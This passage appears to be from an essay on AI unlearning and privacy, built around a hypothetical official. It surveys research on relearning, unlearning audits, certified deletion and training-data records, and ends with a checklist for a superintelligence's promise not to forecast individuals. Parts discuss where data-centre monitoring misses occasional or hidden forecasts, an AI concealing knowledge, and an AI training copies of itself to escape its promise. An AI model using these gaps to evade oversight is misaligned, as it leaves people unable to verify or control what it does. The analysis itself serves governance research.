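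In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from single tosses, or described a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. They weren't reliable, and failed to learn some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at every task the researchers compared them on. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a similar difference. GPT-4o used facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to infer which one had produced some sample text, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. All of these models are now old, and newer ones should do better.

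Deleting Jones's name from the training data would therefore give him limited protection. A model could still learn a lot about an unnamed official who approves large developments shortly after making expensive purchases, and it might then recognise him from a description of his job.

An AI with half of Jones's history missing might also be wrong about him. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on five language models in which the mechanism that let the models draw sound conclusions from new facts also led them to false ones. The models learned to connect things that had appeared together, whether or not they were related. The AI might likewise connect Jones with bribes he never took, which could be worse for him than if it knew everything about him.

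A model can also rediscover removed knowledge by thinking. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then gave the models problems that required the missing algorithm, and let them test their programs and try again.

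Without hints, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms between them, and these tended to be the simpler ones. With a step-by-step description in ordinary language, two of the models recovered all 20 at least some of the time. Some of the successes may have been memories that unlearning had failed to remove, so the results probably overstate how much these models could reinvent. But with only 4 to 12 billion parameters, the models were far less capable than the best systems, so their failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

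An algorithm is a special case, because anyone who thinks hard enough about the problem can find it without further evidence. But however intelligent an AI is, it can't work out from first principles that a man called Jones has put down a deposit on a boat. So a superintelligence could rediscover a forbidden method of forecasting people, but it would still need information about Jones to forecast his next decision. This is the best reason for concentrating on removing records about individuals, even though a single conversation with Jones might be enough to replace them.

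### Ignorance or silence

Suppose you ask an AI whether Jones will take the bribe, and it answers that it doesn't know. This doesn't show that the AI is ignorant, because one that knew and was hiding it could give the same answer. The difference matters to Jones, since an AI that knows could tell somebody else, and he can't feel free around it unless he believes that it doesn't know.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a company which says it has deleted a user's data owes the user some evidence. They judged eleven unlearning methods by four standards:

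- whether the model forgot what it was meant to forget
- whether it kept its other knowledge
- whether outsiders could tell from its answers what it had unlearned
- whether the company could show a measurable change that affected the user's data and not everyone else's

None of the eleven methods met all four criteria. Ten damaged the model's other knowledge, and the remaining one let outsiders detect what was missing. If a model becomes strangely vague whenever somebody mentions Jones, people can infer that it once knew about him and that he asked for that knowledge to be removed.

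The paper's own remedy keeps the original model and uses it to draft every answer. The system then compares the draft's probability under the original model and the unlearned one. If the draft is much more probable under the original, it probably contains something the unlearned model has lost, so the system rejects it and tries again. This improved most of the scores considerably. But the original model still contains the knowledge, and the company runs that model every time anybody asks a question. The user gets evidence that the company has built a second model that differs from the original in the right places, and a filter that withholds the knowledge the original still has.

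An independent auditor could test the method of removal. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) divide some data into batches and pick half of them at random. They train a model on the chosen batches along with other data, make it unlearn those batches, and then try to guess from the finished model which batches were chosen. If the unlearning was perfect, their guesses should be right only half the time.

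The strictest methods come with a mathematical guarantee that, for some number ε, no test result is more than e^ε times as likely for the unlearned model as for one that never saw the data, or vice versa. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely. The auditors use their successful guesses to calculate a minimum value for ε. This minimum was very small for methods with guarantees, but often above 50 for several popular shortcuts. A guarantee with an ε of 50 would be useless, because it would allow a result to be more than a billion trillion times as likely for one model as for the other.

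Such an audit can show that a method fails but not that it works, because a cleverer auditor might have guessed better. It also requires training and unlearning the model many times. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did this with a standard image collection and some Shakespeare, but it would be very expensive for a large commercial model.

Thudi and colleagues show that inspecting a finished model's parameters can't prove that a company removed somebody's data. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and each training step moves it by the average of three numbers, one for each document in a batch. If Jones's file contributes 6 and two other documents contribute 2 and 4, the parameter moves by 4. Three documents unrelated to Jones might contribute 3, 4 and 5, which would also move it by 4. The parameter ends up with the same value either way, so nobody can tell from it which batch the company used.

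Real models have far more parameters, but Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that gave nearly identical training steps for standard models and datasets. A dishonest company could therefore leave its model unchanged and produce a plausible record of having trained it without Jones. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can only offer evidence that it followed a particular procedure designed for outsiders to check.

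This result is about where a model came from. If Jones wants his file back, that is what matters to him. It matters less if he only wants the AI to be unable to predict him, because two models with identical parameters will predict him equally well whatever data they were trained on. In that case, a model's origin is useful only as evidence of what it could predict, which we can't yet fully determine from its parameters.

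### A proof about an unopened letter

Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion, though deletion is narrower than forgetting. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) begins with someone who sends a locked safe and keeps the key. If the recipient returns the safe unopened, the sender knows the recipient can no longer read what is inside. Ordinary encrypted data doesn't work like this, because the recipient can keep a copy after returning or deleting the original. But there is no general way to copy an unknown quantum state.

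In their scheme, Alice sends Bob an encrypted message along with a string of particles. Some particles carry values he will need to decode the message, and others carry check values. She encodes them so that measuring a particle for one kind of value destroys any value of the other kind. Bob doesn't know which particles are which. To delete the message, he measures all of them for check values and sends her the results. If the check values are right, Alice can be confident that he has destroyed what he needed to read the message, even if he gets the key later. If there were twenty check values and Bob had measured every particle the other way, his chance of guessing them all would be about one in a million.

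Alice must not release the key until Bob has sent his results. If Bob had the key earlier, he could read the message and still produce a convincing proof that he had deleted it. The proof therefore works only for a message Bob has never read. It would suit an agent that declines to look, like Salt's neighbour if he had sent the killer's letter back unopened. It can't show that an agent has forgotten something it once knew, so it doesn't help once a company has trained an AI on Jones's file.

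Later researchers extended the idea. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) considers someone who uploads encrypted data to a quantum cloud server and later wants proof that the server has deleted it. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions schemes in which a deleted message stays hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. But these methods don't affect copies held elsewhere. Jones's bank still has his statements and could send them again, and an AI might reconstruct much of their content from other sources.

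### Records of computation

If an inspector can't tell from a finished model what data went into it, a record made during training might help. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls such a record a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer saves intermediate versions of the model together with a log of the training data. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text slightly better than it otherwise would, so the inspector can check whether a document affected the model at the point recorded in the log.

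It is harder to prove that a document was not used in training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a question for future research and notes that Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the developer to show the inspector its data, model and code. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record that a developer can add entries to but not remove them from. An inspector could use it to check whether a given sample was used in training. The record gives the most protection when the inspector can see the training data as well as the model.

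To check such a record for Jones's file, however, the inspector needs the file. Cryptography may help with this. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes early systems in which a developer first commits to a dataset and model, and can later prove things about them without revealing them. A harder problem is that even if the record shows the file was absent, other data may have described Jones.

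Records could also cover what an AI does after training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would intercept everything entering or leaving a data centre and store a hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but if the operator later hands the data over, an inspector can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices inside the data centre that would log random samples of the AI chips' inputs and outputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses rerunning small parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

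These proposals are better at catching large computations than small ones. Suppose a data centre handles a million requests a day and inspectors examine 1,000 at random. If 10,000 requests are forbidden forecasts, the inspectors will almost certainly see at least one. If only 100 are, their chance is less than 10 per cent. A forecast can also take very little computation. Once God had the odds from Jones's record, accounting for the boat took a single multiplication.

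The inspectors would also have to recognise when the AI was making a forecast. An AI that schedules planning meetings might estimate how each official will vote as one step in a larger calculation. From the record, the inspectors could tell which program ran and what its inputs were, but not what its internal activity represented. Researchers can sometimes work this out with probes, but not reliably.

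### A checklist for one promise

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's planning system and promises not to forecast what individual officials will do. To mean anything, the promise has to cover at least seven things. The table gives a possible wording for each and shows whether anyone has a method for checking or enforcing it.

| | What the promise says | Is there a known method? |
|---|---|---|
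| Scope | The AI will not estimate what any named official will do. It may estimate rates for groups of 1,000 or more. | In part. Inspectors can check what the AI reports, but not everything it represents internally. |
| Data | It will not train on or look up officials' bank records, purchases or private messages. | In part. Developers can filter known records, and new kinds of log may show that a given file was absent. Neither covers scattered clues. |
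| Computation | It will not run such a forecast, even as a step in another task. | In part. Sampling can catch forecasting on a large scale, but not an occasional or hidden forecast. |
| Memory | It will delete what it learns about an official when a case closes. | In part. Retraining without the data works but is expensive. Nobody can prove that an ordinary file has no other copy. |
| Successors and copies | Every copy of the AI, and every system it helps to build, will be under the same rule. | No. |
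| Exceptions | A court may order a forecast of one official if there is evidence of planned violence. | Yes. Courts already issue warrants, and they can publish how many. |
| Ending the promise | Only the legislature and the court together can end it, and they must announce it. | Yes for people and institutions, but not for the AI itself. |

Groups must have a minimum size because a forecast for a small group can amount to a forecast for each member. If Jones is one of three officials in an office and the AI reports that all three will probably take bribes, it has told you that Jones probably will.

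The exceptions would be impossible if the AI could not forecast anyone at all. O'Brien and colleagues found a weakness in filtering that is useful here. An AI that never trained on Jones's records can still use them when somebody supplies them, so the court could keep the records and hand them over only when it grants an order. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for dangerous biology, where a company could let its AI use a restricted database only when working for trusted users. Afterwards the company would delete the copy of the AI that saw the records and go back to the original. Nobody could prove that the company had really deleted the copy, but this is still much simpler than unlearning.

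No method covers successors, because knowledge can pass from one system to another without the original data, as in *Position*'s example of the worked solutions. If the planning AI's decisions reflect what it knows about officials, a new system trained on those decisions may learn some of it, even without the original files. A register of large training runs would help to find powerful successors, but it wouldn't find a small program, written by the AI or by an official's rival, that only predicts how officials will vote.

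Anybody who can copy the AI and train it further can secretly end the promise, whatever the document says. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that this might not take much data, even for a model built to be ignorant from the start. The legislature and the court would therefore need joint control of the model's parameters, for instance by each holding part of the key that unlocks them, as well as a legal right to be consulted. The AI can also end the promise if it can obtain its own computers and train a copy of itself. It would then remain ignorant of Jones only as long as it chose to, like a sovereign who can repeal any law that binds him.
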